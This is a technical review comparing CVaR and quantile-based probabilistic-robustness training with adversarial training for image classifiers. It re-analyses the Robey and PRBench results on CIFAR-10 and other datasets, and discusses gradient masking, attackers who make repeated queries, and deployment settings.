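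Their construction also uses holes, but it first uses up the tolerance. Near each of the m points, all the classifiers err on the same region, which contains exactly a fraction ρ of the perturbations. Adding a hole of any size then pushes a classifier over the limit. The losses can again form all 2^m patterns for any m, so they can be arbitrarily rich even though the classifiers are simple.

From this they proved that, for any number of examples m and any proper learner, there is a class and a data distribution on which some classifier in the class has zero loss, but the learner has at least a 1/7 chance of returning one with a loss above 1/8. The proof rules out a general guarantee based on the VC dimension alone. Because this class is also artificial, the proof does not show that ordinary networks are hard to train at a 1% tolerance.

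#### Competing with a stricter tolerance

The difficulty comes from the sharp threshold, at which an arbitrarily small change in the failure probability changes the loss from 0 to 1. Raman and colleagues avoid it by comparing the learner with a slightly stricter standard. The learner minimises the quantile loss on the training data at a tolerance ρ* below ρ. Its loss on new data at tolerance ρ is then at most τ above the best loss that any classifier in the class achieves at ρ*. With high probability, this holds once the number of examples reaches the order of

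$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}}{(\rho-\rho^*)^2\,\tau^2}$$

up to logarithmic factors and a term for the confidence level. The proof places a third loss between the two. It is 0 for failure probabilities up to ρ*, 1 from ρ upwards, and a straight ramp in between. A ramp with limited slope cannot react sharply to tiny holes, so its average over the training data is close to its average over new data for all classifiers in the class at once.

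A steeper slope raises the upper bound on the number of examples needed, through the factor 1/(ρ − ρ*)². With ρ = 0.01, this factor is 40,000 when ρ* = 0.005 and a million when ρ* = 0.009. Real problems may need far fewer examples.

With the 0-1 loss, CVaR equals the ramp min{q/ρ, 1}, where q is the failure probability. Bungert and colleagues used this ramp to prove that a best classifier exists. Raman and colleagues proved that when the VC dimension is finite, proper learning succeeds for any loss that is a function of the failure probability with bounded slope, and that minimising the average loss on the training data is enough. The ramp's slope is at most 1/ρ, so the theorem applies to it, and the number of examples needed grows in proportion to 1/ρ². CVaR with the 0-1 loss is therefore learnable where the quantile objective may not be, but the theorem doesn't cover the cross-entropy version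 that developers train on.

Finite VC dimension is not always necessary either. The classifiers that answer 1 except at finitely many points can produce any pattern of labels on any finite set, so their VC dimension is infinite. But uniform noise hits the exceptional points with probability zero, so all of these classifiers have the same loss under noise.

Raman and colleagues also show that adversarial training, which minimises the worst-case loss on the training data, yields a classifier whose quantile loss on new data is at most τ above the lowest worst-case loss in the class, for any noise distribution over the perturbation set. This guarantee also needs a number of examples proportional to 1/ρ². Adversarial training may therefore generalise at a 1% tolerance even where it does not generalise against attackers.

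All of these guarantees weaken quickly as ρ falls. In the linear calculation, covering an attacker with half the budget takes a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁶⁷. The factor 1/ρ² is then about 10³³⁴, so the bounds are useless long before ρ is that small.

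## Clean accuracy and random noise compared with adversarial training

The two main comparisons of the CVaR method with adversarial training gave conflicting results. Robey and colleagues found that the CVaR method beat every form of adversarial training they tried, on both clean images and random noise. Zhang and colleagues found in PRBench that adversarial training was better on random noise, and suggested that there may be little practical need for methods designed for random noise. Most of the disagreement comes from how each group counts images that the network misclassifies without noise.

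### The original comparison

Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, and a four-layer network on MNIST. They drew uniform noise within ±8/255 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN and ±0.3 for MNIST, and tested each image on 100 draws. Besides standard training, noise training, tilting and the L^q norm, they ran five kinds of adversarial training. These included PGD training, the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM), DALE (from an earlier paper by the same group) and TRADES, which adds a penalty to the clean loss when an attack changes the network's predictions. All figures below are percentages.

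| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 ProbAcc(0.01) | SVHN clean | SVHN ProbAcc(0.01) | MNIST clean | MNIST ProbAcc(0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38 | 79.17 | 94.44 | 89.42 | 99.37 | 96.66 |
| Noise | 94.21 | 79.19 | 94.69 | 89.92 | 99.42 | 97.30 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38 | 82.32 | 91.19 | 83.82 | 99.16 | 98.34 |
| Adversarial (DALE) | 84.83 | 82.90 | 93.85 | 89.19 | – | – |
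| CVaR | 93.82 | 88.55 | 95.00 | 91.74 | 99.32 | 98.54 |

On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was about half a point lower for the CVaR network than for standard training, and ten points lower for PGD training. The CVaR network also had the highest quantile accuracy on all three datasets. On MNIST its lead over PGD training was 0.2 points, or 20 images out of 10,000. On SVHN the PGD figure of 83.82 is the same as the TRADES figure in that column, which may be a copying error.

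Robey and colleagues describe the CIFAR-10 lead as more than six points over all baselines. The lead over PGD training is that large, but the lead over DALE is 5.65 points. They also write that the lead grows as the tolerance shrinks. The lead over noise training does grow, from 5.1 points at ρ = 0.1 to 9.4 at ρ = 0.01, but the lead over PGD training falls from 8.3 points to 6.2. The PGD-trained network loses less than one point of quantile accuracy over that range, because noise rarely changes its correct predictions, while the CVaR network loses almost three. The PGD-trained network would presumably have the higher quantile accuracy at a small enough tolerance.

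### PRBench

Zhang and colleagues ran a much larger comparison of 13 training methods, with 229 models trained across seven datasets and ten architectures. For CIFAR-10 they used the same ResNet-18 and noise range, with ten PGD steps of size 2/255 for adversarial training and 20 draws per image for CVaR. They also added their own adversarial method, KL-PGD. Like TRADES, it searches for the perturbation that moves the predicted probabilities furthest from those for the clean image, but it then trains on the perturbed image with ordinary cross-entropy.

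| Training | Clean accuracy | ProbAcc(0.01) | Generalisation gap, noise accuracy | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85 | 89.82 | 6.24 | 3 |
| Noise | 94.17 | 94.90 | 4.83 | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91 | 92.56 | 3.90 | 61 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83 | 98.01 | 11.40 | 30 |
| Adversarial (TRADES) | 83.34 | 98.22 | 10.29 | 25 |
| Adversarial (KL-PGD) | 87.55 | 98.14 | 7.28 | 27 |

All six adversarial methods reached a quantile accuracy of at least 97.8%, well above noise training and CVaR. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves robustness to noise "for free". They also propose what they call a bold hypothesis, that strong adversarial training leaves limited practical need for separate methods. They qualify this in an appendix, saying that the hypothesis reflects their evaluation setting and does not make such methods obsolete.

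The improvement comes with no loss of clean accuracy or increase in training time only for a developer who has already decided to train adversarially. For anyone else, PGD training lowers clean accuracy by 11 points and takes ten times as long, while KL-PGD lowers it by seven points and takes nine times as long.

### The same results with one denominator

Since PRBench leaves out images that the network misclassifies when clean, its 98.01% for PGD training is 98.01% of 83.83% of the test set, or 82.2% of all images. Dividing by clean accuracy converts the figures of Robey and colleagues in the other direction. For CIFAR-10 at ρ = 0.01, the two studies then look like this:

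| Training | Robey and colleagues, all images | PRBench, all images | Robey and colleagues, correct images only | PRBench, correct images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.2 | 85.2 | 83.9 | 89.8 |
| Noise | 79.2 | 89.4 | 84.1 | 94.9 |
| CVaR | 88.6 | 83.2 | 94.4 | 92.6 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 82.3 | 82.2 | 97.6 | 98.0 |

The two studies agree on how CVaR compares with PGD training, although their results seemed to conflict. In both, CVaR scores higher when all images are counted, though its lead in PRBench is only one point, and PGD training scores higher when only correctly classified images are counted.

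The conversion is slightly inexact because the count over all images also includes any image that the network misclassifies when clean but gets right on 99% of noisy copies. Similar images occurred with the FGSM-trained SVHN network of Robey and colleagues. It had 80.7% clean accuracy and 85.6% accuracy under noise, so at least 4.9% of the images were misclassified when clean but classified correctly on some noisy copies.

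Computing quantile accuracy over only the correctly classified images is reasonable for studying how stable the right answers are, but a developer choosing a network to deploy cares about how many answers are right, so all images have to count. For example, a classifier that answers "cat" to everything has 10% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, yet its quantile accuracy over correctly classified images is 100%.

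Zhang and colleagues give a different reason for their choice. They examined the original code and object that it includes images misclassified when clean, since keeping the same wrong answer under noise is not robustness. The objection would be serious if those images counted as successes, but the published results rule that out. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network misclassifies about 16% of clean images. Its quantile accuracy is 82.3%, but would be close to 98% if stable wrong answers counted as successes. Quantile accuracy is also below clean accuracy in all 29 rows of results that Robey and colleagues report, and their formula compares each prediction with the true label, so an image that stays wrong is a failure.

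In support, Zhang and colleagues cite another paper's rule that a misclassified image should have a robustness of zero. Robey and colleagues' average over all images follows this rule, but PRBench leaves misclassified images out of its average. PRBench does divide by all test images when computing adversarial accuracy, so its attack and noise columns are not directly comparable.

Of all images, the PGD-trained network in PRBench misclassifies 16.2% when clean and a further 1.7% under noise at the 1% tolerance. The figures are 5.8% and 4.8% for the noise-trained network, and 10.1% and 6.7% for the CVaR network. Adversarial training leaves fewer errors due to noise than the other two methods, but it adds more clean errors than the noise errors it removes.

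### Where the studies really differ

With the denominator settled, the papers disagree most about noise training. Robey and colleagues found that its quantile accuracy on CIFAR-10 was within 0.02 points of standard training's. In PRBench, it raised the share of all images that pass from 85.2% to 89.4%. A gain is expected because the training and test noise come from the same distribution, and Ford and colleagues also found one. The appendix of Robey and colleagues gives settings for the other baselines but not for noise training, so it is unclear why they saw no gain. Much of the CVaR method's 9.4-point lead over noise training in their paper could come from this weak baseline.

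The CVaR results differ too. The CVaR network of Robey and colleagues has 93.8% clean accuracy and 88.6% quantile accuracy over all images. These figures are much closer to those of the noise-trained network in PRBench (94.2% and 89.4%) than to those of the CVaR network in PRBench (89.9% and 83.2%). One explanation is that cross-validation picked a tolerance of 1 or more for CIFAR-10, which turns the algorithm into noise training with 20 draws per image. The headline result for tail training would then be a result for well-executed noise training.

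The experiments of Bungert and colleagues suggest the same thing, since their quantile accuracy with the original loss never exceeded 82% at tolerances from 0.01 to 0.5. The evidence is still circumstantial, and PRBench doesn't settle the question because it lists the number of draws for CVaR but not the tolerance.

The two studies report different results even for standard training. They use the same network, initial learning rate and weight decay, and similar schedules (115 epochs in one, 100 in the other), but the share of images that pass at the 1% tolerance is 79.2% in one and 85.2% in the other. This six-point difference is about as large as the CVaR method's lead over adversarial training in the original paper. Neither study reports how much its results vary between training runs, so leads of a few points deserve little confidence unless they recur across datasets.

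### Seven datasets

PRBench publishes the two figures needed for that check. Multiplying them gives the share of all test images that a network classifies correctly both when clean and on at least 99% of noisy copies, shown in the table below. The network is a ResNet-18 except on MNIST, where it is the small convolutional network.

| Dataset | Standard | Noise | CVaR | PGD | KL-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
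| MNIST | 94.7 | 97.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 98.0 |
| SVHN | 91.0 | 93.5 | 91.7 | 88.1 | 90.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.2 | 89.4 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 85.9 |
| CINIC-10 | 36.2 | 78.8 | 69.0 | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.5 | 64.6 | 60.7 | 55.9 | 62.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 56.0 | 58.3 | 54.9 | 48.9 | 55.3 |
| ImageNet-50 | 76.9 | 76.8 | 73.3 | 62.9 | 69.0 |

Plain noise training does best or ties for best everywhere except on MNIST. PRBench compares noise training with CVaR on 15 combinations of dataset and convolutional network, and noise training does better on 14 of them by this measure. It also beats every adversarial method on every combination except those with MNIST. On the 224-by-224 photographs of ImageNet-50, noise of this size is so mild that standard training does just as well.

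CVaR beats PGD training on 12 of the 15 combinations, in line with the original paper, but several of the wins are by less than a point. KL-PGD beats CVaR on 11 of the 15. PGD training usually represents adversarial training in these comparisons, but it is not the strongest adversarial training method for clean accuracy. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, KL-PGD gains 3.7 points of clean accuracy over PGD training and loses only 1.6 points of accuracy under AutoAttack.

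Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned five pretrained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, though without CVaR. For the largest, ViT-L, 94.9% of all images pass with standard training, 96.0% with noise training and 86.5% with PGD training. Pretraining accounts for most of the pass rate, and noise training adds about one percentage point.

Noise training is not a defence against attackers, and the CVaR networks in PRBench also have close to zero accuracy under strong attacks.

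### Noise larger than the training range

So far the test noise has stayed within the range used in training. Zhang and colleagues also measured noise accuracy with uniform noise up to ±0.12, almost four times as wide. As a share of all CIFAR-10 test images, the average accuracy of the ResNet-18 networks was:

| Noise range | Standard | Noise | CVaR | PGD | KL-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±8/255 (0.031) | 92.6 | 93.3 | 88.7 | 83.5 | 87.2 |
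| ±0.08 | 72.3 | 85.6 | 78.9 | 82.1 | 85.7 |
| ±0.10 | 58.5 | 77.5 | 70.7 | 81.0 | 84.5 |
| ±0.12 | 44.6 | 66.4 | 61.4 | 79.5 | 82.9 |

Adversarial training is much better once the noise is large. The PGD-trained network loses four points of accuracy from the narrowest noise range to the widest, while the noise-trained network loses 27. In the linear calculation with equal weights, widening the noise from ±8/255 to ±0.12 raises the margin needed at a 1% tolerance from 2.4% of the attacker's reach to about 9%. A network that withstands even a modest fraction of an 8/255 attack already has that much margin, so the wider noise does it little harm.

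This is the best argument for adversarial training as protection against noise, and it applies when the size of the noise isn't known in advance. If the size is known, a developer can train on larger noise instead. PRBench partly tests this with networks trained on Gaussian noise confined to the same pixel box. This noise is stronger than uniform noise. Within ±0.1, it cuts an ordinarily trained network to 44.2% noise accuracy, roughly what uniform noise does within ±0.12. The network trained on the Gaussian noise kept 93.3% clean accuracy and classified 79.6% of all images correctly under uniform noise within ±0.12. That second figure is about the same as for PGD training, while the clean accuracy is more than nine points higher.

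CVaR training is less accurate than noise training at every noise level in this test, so emphasizing the worst draws did not extend the network's robustness beyond the training range.

### Generalisation gaps

The benefits of tail training are also claimed to carry over better from training images to new ones. PRBench measures this by subtracting noise accuracy on test images from noise accuracy on training images. On CIFAR-10, the gap is 3.9 points for CVaR, 4.8 for noise training and 11.4 for PGD training.

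These gaps cannot use the same denominator as the accuracies beside them, because the PGD-trained network has 99.63% noise accuracy on the test set, and adding 11.4 points would give 111% on the training set. The numbers make sense if the gaps are computed over all images, with noise accuracy of 83.5% on test images and 94.9% on training images. Nearly all of the gap would then be a gap in clean accuracy, since noise rarely changes this network's correct answers.

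Tail and noise training give smaller gaps than adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but not always on CIFAR-100, although Zhang and colleagues describe the advantage as consistent. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the gap is 23.9 points for CVaR and 24.8 for noise training, and three of the six adversarial methods have smaller gaps. Adversarial logit pairing, which penalizes differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images, has the smallest, at 3.7 points. That small gap is no advantage, because the network has hardly learned the training set. Its clean accuracy is only 43.7%, and its noise accuracy on the training images works out to about 47%.

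Their theory of the gaps concerns how smoothly the loss gradient varies with the network's parameters θ. If small changes in θ produce small changes in the gradient, one training example more or less has a limited effect on the final network, and the gap shrinks as the dataset grows. The worst-case loss lacks this property, because a tiny change in θ can move the most harmful perturbation to a different place. Its gradient satisfies only

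$$\|\nabla f(\theta_2)-\nabla f(\theta_1)\|\le\psi\,\|\theta_2-\theta_1\|+\phi$$

The constant φ allows for these jumps and adds a term to the bound on the generalisation gap. This term grows with the number of training steps and does not shrink with more data. Zhang and colleagues state that the CVaR objective is as smooth as the underlying loss, up to a constant, so that φ disappears.

That cannot be right in general, because the CVaR can have a kink even when the loss for each perturbation is smooth. Let the loss be 2 + θδ, with scalar θ and δ uniform between −1 and 1. For each δ, the loss is linear in θ, so its gradient is constant. The worst share ρ of perturbations are those nearest δ = 1 when θ is positive and those nearest δ = −1 when θ is negative. The CVaR is therefore 2 + (1 − ρ)|θ|, and its slope jumps from −(1 − ρ) to 1 − ρ as θ passes zero. At ρ = 0.01 the jump is 99% as large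 as for the worst-case loss. At ρ = 1 there is no jump, so the theory does cover noise training, but it gives no reason to expect training on a small tail to generalise better than adversarial training.

### Training time

Robey and colleagues present their method as needing considerably less computation than adversarial training, but PRBench found that an epoch took about twice as long with CVaR as with PGD training. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, an epoch took 61 seconds with CVaR and 30 with PGD. The times were 313 and 165 seconds with the wider WideResNet-28-10, and 425 and 215 seconds on Tiny-ImageNet.

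Zhang and colleagues also tried a filter that reduces the work of generating attacks in adversarial training. Added to TRADES, it cut the time per epoch from 25 to 16 seconds with no loss of clean accuracy, and halved the generalisation gap.

Zhang and colleagues combine accuracy, robustness, generalisation gaps and training time into one score with equal weights, and adversarial methods score highest. Clean accuracy is only one of the seven components, and two others measure noise robustness only on images that the model classifies correctly without noise, so a loss of clean accuracy has little effect on the score.

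### Adversarial training with more data

Both studies trained their CIFAR-10 networks on the usual 50,000 images. The strongest adversarially trained networks use far more. The top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, a WideResNet-94-16 published in 2024, trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. It has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack.

That clean accuracy is almost ten points above PRBench's PGD-trained ResNet-18, 3.8 points above its CVaR network, and within 0.2 points of the CVaR result that Robey and colleagues published. The main argument for the tail objectives was that they avoid the drop in clean accuracy caused by adversarial training, but most of that drop disappears with enough data and compute.

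On CIFAR-100, too, adversarial training with extra data beats the published CVaR networks on clean images while also resisting attacks. In PRBench, a WideResNet-28-10 has 79.4% clean accuracy with standard training, 72.0% with CVaR and 61.1% with PGD training. The leading CIFAR-100 network on RobustBench, a WideResNet-70-16 adversarially trained with 50 million synthetic images, has 75.2% clean accuracy and 42.7% accuracy under AutoAttack.

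RobustBench does not list accuracy under random noise, but in PRBench, about 98% of the images that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classifies correctly also pass at the 1% tolerance, whatever the architecture. If this holds for the leading network, around 92% of all test images would pass, compared with 90.6% for a noise-trained WideResNet-28-10 and 96.0% for the noise-trained ViT-L.

The clean-accuracy gap has not closed completely. An ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 reaches 95.55% on CIFAR-10 without extra data, and the ordinarily trained ViT-L reaches 98.46%. Standard training also benefits from extra data, so a fair comparison would use a standard network of the same size trained on the same synthetic images, and would probably show a gap wider than two points. For developers who cannot train on 300 million extra images, the relevant gap is the seven to eleven points in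 PRBench.

Neither study trained a CVaR network on synthetic images. Switching to a larger network alone, from ResNet-18 to WideResNet-28-10, lowered the clean accuracy of CVaR training on CIFAR-10 from 89.9% to 87.8%, but raised that of PGD training from 83.8% to 86.7%.

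## Results against attackers who search or try repeatedly

Tests with random noise show little about how a network fares against an attacker who searches for its failures. Robey and colleagues also ran PGD against their networks, with ten steps on MNIST. The table gives the percentage of test images each network classified correctly under this attack, at the same perturbation limits as in the noise tests.

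| Training | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.25 | 2.72 | 0.01 |
| Noise | 1.08 | 2.08 | 5.23 |
| Tilted loss (TERM) | 8.93 | 18.33 | 11.27 |
| L^q norm | 3.24 | 18.30 | 3.91 |
| CVaR | 0.71 | 3.11 | 26.03 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 47.07 | 44.89 | 94.45 |

On CIFAR-10, the CVaR network did slightly worse than the network with standard training. The tilted loss and the L^q norm kept about 18% accuracy under attack on SVHN, but they lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 and 4.1 points respectively. The EVaR networks in the PRASS paper kept 4% to 5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) likewise say that CVaR and EVaR training struggle to stay competitive on adversarial accuracy, although they test neither.

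### What stronger attacks found

PRBench tested its CVaR networks with 10-step and 20-step PGD, AutoAttack and a 20-step C&W attack, which is presumably PGD run on the logit gap. The table includes VGG-19, an older convolutional network, and two CIFAR-10 networks trained with other methods for comparison.

| Training | Dataset and network | 10-step PGD | 20-step PGD | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
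| CVaR | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 41.79 | 33.45 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CVaR | CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 38.12 | 34.88 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| CVaR | CINIC-10, ResNet-18 | 24.97 | 20.11 | 0.01 | 0.0 |
| CVaR | SVHN, ResNet-18 | 31.81 | 13.15 | 5.22 | 0.78 |
| CVaR | CIFAR-100, VGG-19 | 9.45 | 6.95 | 0.13 | 0.0 |
| CVaR | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.0 |
| CVaR | MNIST, small network | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.0 |
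| Noise | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 50.86 | 49.46 | 49.18 | 46.34 |

The CVaR ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 has zero accuracy under the C&W attack, although it comes within nine points of the PGD-trained network under 10-step PGD and has six points more clean accuracy. Each successful attack produces a perturbation that anyone can check by running the network on it, so zero accuracy means that a harmful perturbation exists for essentially every test image.

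The two studies report very different results for CVaR training, and neither study's are consistently higher. On CIFAR-10, the CVaR network of Robey and colleagues had a PGD accuracy of 0.71%, and the one in PRBench had 41.79%. On MNIST, the figures were 26.03% and 0.30%. Different tolerances could explain the differences. On CIFAR-10, the network of Robey and colleagues performs under attack like their noise-trained one, which is consistent with the suspicion that cross-validation picked a tolerance of 1 or more. The 26% on MNIST is harder to interpret because they ran no stronger attack on that network.

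### Why PGD missed the failures

Gradient masking is the most likely reason for the collapse on CIFAR-10, although this is an inference from the scores. The 20-step PGD and C&W attacks presumably differ only in the loss they maximize, yet accuracy fell from 33.45% under PGD to zero under C&W. The PGD-trained network's accuracy fell by 0.3 points between the same two attacks. So harmful perturbations existed within the allowed range, but the cross-entropy gradient did not lead to them.

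Increasing the number of attack steps gave similar results. Going from ten steps to twenty lowered the accuracy of the PGD-trained network by 1.4 points, but that of the CVaR network by 8.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 18.7 on SVHN. The attack had therefore not converged against the CVaR network after ten steps, even though four steps of 2/255, the size that Zhang and colleagues used in CIFAR-10 training, can take a pixel from its starting value to the edge of the budget.

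Other defences have shown the same pattern, sometimes more strongly. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024), networks with masked gradients kept 80% to 90% accuracy under standard PGD, although other attacks could break them completely. Croce and Hein found that the cross-entropy version of their attack could fall 89 points short of the best attack on the same network, while the largest shortfall for their logit-gap version was under 12 points. GAIR-AT is more similar to tail training, because it gives extra weight to easily attacked images during adversarial training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) reports that GAIR-AT's accuracy held up under the cross-entropy attack in AutoAttack but fell sharply under the other three.

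One possible mechanism is saturation, where large logits push p_y so close to 1 that the cross-entropy has no usable gradient. The C&W loss avoids this by using the logits directly.

It is less clear why CVaR training would cause saturation. Networks trained with standard or noise training are also very confident, yet 10-step PGD reduces their accuracy on CIFAR-10 to less than 0.3%. One guess is that the uneven weights in the CVaR algorithm contribute. At small ρ, a single perturbation can get a weight of 5, which acts like a fivefold learning rate for that image and could increase the logits.

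#### What would confirm it

The quickest test is to divide all the logits by a constant and rerun PGD. If accuracy then falls close to zero, saturation was protecting the network. If it doesn't, the loss surface may be misleading, for example because it is flat near the image and steeper further out. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) checks for this by plotting cross-entropy and accuracy after a one-step attack against the perturbation budget. Cross-entropy grows linearly with the budget, as it should without masking, and accuracy falls to zero at large budgets.

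A developer can also run Square Attack, which uses no gradients, by itself. If it beats PGD, the gradients are misleading. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) uses this kind of comparison to diagnose gradient masking in two other defences, where attacks without gradients beat AutoAttack's usual result. PRBench reports only the combined AutoAttack score, so it doesn't provide this comparison for its CVaR networks. Another test is to compute perturbations on a noise-trained network and apply them to the CVaR network. If these do more damage than PGD run on the CVaR network itself, masking is the likely explanation.

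*Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) found defences that generally passed the usual checks but lost much of their accuracy under a new attack. For the CVaR networks, these checks would only identify the cause, because AutoAttack has already established how robust the networks are.

The cause matters less than the practice of reporting PGD accuracy. Two of the seven components of PRBench's composite score are 20-step PGD accuracy and the gap in PGD accuracy between training and test images. The CVaR network on CIFAR-10 therefore gets credit for 33.45% accuracy and for a gap of only 1.1 points, compared with 25 for PGD training. Under AutoAttack its accuracy would be zero, which would make the small gap meaningless.

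### The apparent gain from a lower tolerance

Robey and colleagues plot clean accuracy against adversarial accuracy to support their claim that ρ moves the algorithm between average and worst case. As they lower ρ, clean accuracy falls and adversarial accuracy rises. They measured adversarial accuracy only with PGD, so the rise could come from masked gradients rather than real robustness.

The CVaR network in PRBench gives a reason to suspect masking. It has lower clean accuracy and much higher PGD accuracy than noise training gives, which matches the plot's pattern for a small tolerance, but its robustness is not real. This is one network at an unstated tolerance, and the points in the plot could differ from it. Still, the linear calculation also makes a large real gain implausible, because cutting the tolerance from 10% to 1% protects against only about two more percent of the attacker's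 budget.

The plot also doesn't describe the networks with the best results on noise. The CIFAR-10 network behind the headline result kept 0.71% accuracy under PGD. A developer who wants more adversarial accuracy has to choose a different network and give up some of the results that made the method attractive. Rerunning the sweep with AutoAttack would show whether that network is more accurate under attack.

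### Attackers who only try again

An attacker doesn't need gradients if the system allows repeated tries. Suppose random noise makes the network misclassify an image with probability q, and the attacker submits N independently perturbed copies. At least one succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-q)^N$$

An image with q = 0.01 just meets a 1% tolerance, but an attacker succeeds 63% of the time with 100 tries and 99% with 500.

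| Random tries | q = 1% | q = 0.1% | q = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |

To limit an attacker with 100 tries to a 5% chance of success, the failure probability must be about 0.05%, a twentieth of the usual tolerance. Verifying this for a single image with 95% confidence takes about 6,000 random draws without a failure. If a classifier makes no errors on PRBench's 100 draws for an image, its failure probability on that image could still be as high as 3%.

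Most images fail far less often than the limit allows, so the calculation overstates what random tries achieve on a whole dataset. PRBench's noise evaluation is in effect an attack with 100 random tries. Of the CIFAR-10 images that the CVaR network classifies correctly when clean, a single random draw defeats 1.3% on average. With 100 draws, at least 7.4% fail, because that share fails on two or more draws, while AutoAttack defeats all the correctly classified images.

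CVaR at ρ = 1/N is also an upper bound on the expected loss that an attacker with N random tries can cause. An attacker who draws N perturbations from the noise and keeps the most harmful one can make any given perturbation at most N times as likely as it was under the noise, and CVaR at ρ = 1/N is the largest expected loss over all distributions with that cap. For example, CVaR at ρ = 0.01 bounds the expected loss from an attacker with 100 tries.

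The quantile objective gives no such bound. An image with q = 0.01 has a quantile loss of zero at a 1% tolerance, although an attacker with 100 random tries usually wins. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer a loss of 0, the CVaR of that image is 1. At q = 0.001, the CVaR is 0.1 and the attacker's true chance of success is 9.5%. CVaR is therefore the better measure for a developer concerned about repeated tries, who can read 1/ρ as the number of random tries it covers. This holds for the true CVaR, but not for an estimate from 20 draws.

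### Attackers who learn from each answer

Independent tries are the weakest use of repeated access because the attacker makes no use of earlier answers. If the system returns scores, the attacker can test which changes move them in the right direction. For a linear classifier on CIFAR-10, the attacker can find the sign of every weight with 3,073 queries, one on the clean image and one for each of the 3,072 pixel values. The strongest attack requires only these signs.

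If an image barely meets a 1% tolerance and the decision boundary is flat, an attacker who measures and combines six random directions has even odds of success, and one who combines ten has an 86% chance. The attacker uses one query to measure each direction, one for the clean image and one for the combined perturbation. That makes eight queries for even odds, compared with about 67 random tries, and twelve for 86%, compared with about 196. A real network is not exactly linear, so an attacker would need more queries than this, but the counts show how quickly an attacker can use feedback to get past a 1% tolerance.

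Square Attack follows a similar idea without assuming linearity. It tries random changes to square patches and keeps those that help. Masked gradients do not slow down Square Attack or transfer attacks, in which the attacker trains a substitute network and computes perturbations on it.

The main comparisons provide little evidence about either kind of attacker. Robey and colleagues used only PGD, and PRBench reports no transfer attack and no separate result for Square Attack. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (September 2026) evaluate with PGD and C&W. The AutoAttack scores show that harmful perturbations exist for nearly every image, but not how many queries an attacker without access to the weights would need to find one for a tail-trained network. That number would matter to a developer who keeps the weights secret and limits queries, and measuring it on existing networks would take little work.

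### When a tolerance means something

A 1% tolerance is a sensible specification when the perturbation does not depend on the network, as with sensor noise. The developer can then reduce errors further by repetition. If a camera takes five frames of the same object with independent noise and each frame is misclassified with probability 1%, a majority vote is wrong about once in 100,000 times. The vote gives no protection against a perturbation that an attacker has found by searching, because the attacker can put the same perturbation in every frame.

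A tolerance can also work against an attacker who gets only a few tries. At q = 0.01, an attacker with five tries and no useful feedback has a 4.9% chance of success against an image at the limit. If each try costs c and success is worth G, random tries pay off on average only when G exceeds c/q, so at q = 0.01 the attack costs on average a hundred times as much as one that always works. This could deter someone who has to appear in person and risks arrest after each failure.

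None of this helps when an attacker can try without limit. An attacker who has a copy of the network can test thousands of perturbed images offline and submit only one that works, so the system receives a single try. The copy also provides gradients, and the AutoAttack results show what an attacker can do with them. An attacker with many possible targets doesn't need to try any of them more than once. If they submit 10,000 different images, each with a 1% chance of being misclassified, about 100 get through. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether each failure adds harm or a single failure causes all of it.

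### Deployments without an adversary

Defenders of tail training can reply that many classifiers never face an attacker. A network that sorts parts on a production line, for example, has to cope with dust and bad lighting but not with anyone trying to fool it. Robey and colleagues support their argument about rare perturbations by citing work suggesting that adversarial examples occupy regions of small volume. Zhang and colleagues consider robustness to random noise arguably more relevant to real applications, since it leaves a residual risk that a developer can manage.

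The argument about rare events is right that these regions have little volume, but how often an input lands in one depends on who chooses the perturbation. A region that uniform noise hits once in 10¹⁰⁰ draws will rarely affect a sensor, but an attacker using the model's gradient may be able to reach it easily. It therefore matters to a developer whether anyone would gain from a wrong answer and can influence the input.

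Consumer-facing systems often have the most motivated users, although Zhang and colleagues suggest that these systems may put more weight on clean accuracy and safety-critical applications more on adversarial accuracy. Spam filters and image moderation systems get inputs from anonymous people who can try again for free, some of whom would not think of themselves as attackers. A seller whose photo a marketplace rejects may crop it, compress it and upload it again until it passes, which is a repeated-tries attack that requires no knowledge of machine learning. On a production line, tolerating errors on a small fraction of perturbations may be adequate, even though an error there might injure someone.

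Adversarial training does not fully protect systems exposed to attackers either. For the PGD-trained ResNet-18 in PRBench, an attacker can still turn a right answer into a wrong one on more than a third of the CIFAR-10 test set. The network has 46% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with zero for CVaR, and adversarial training with more data does better still. A developer who expects attacks will want query limits and human review whichever training method they use.

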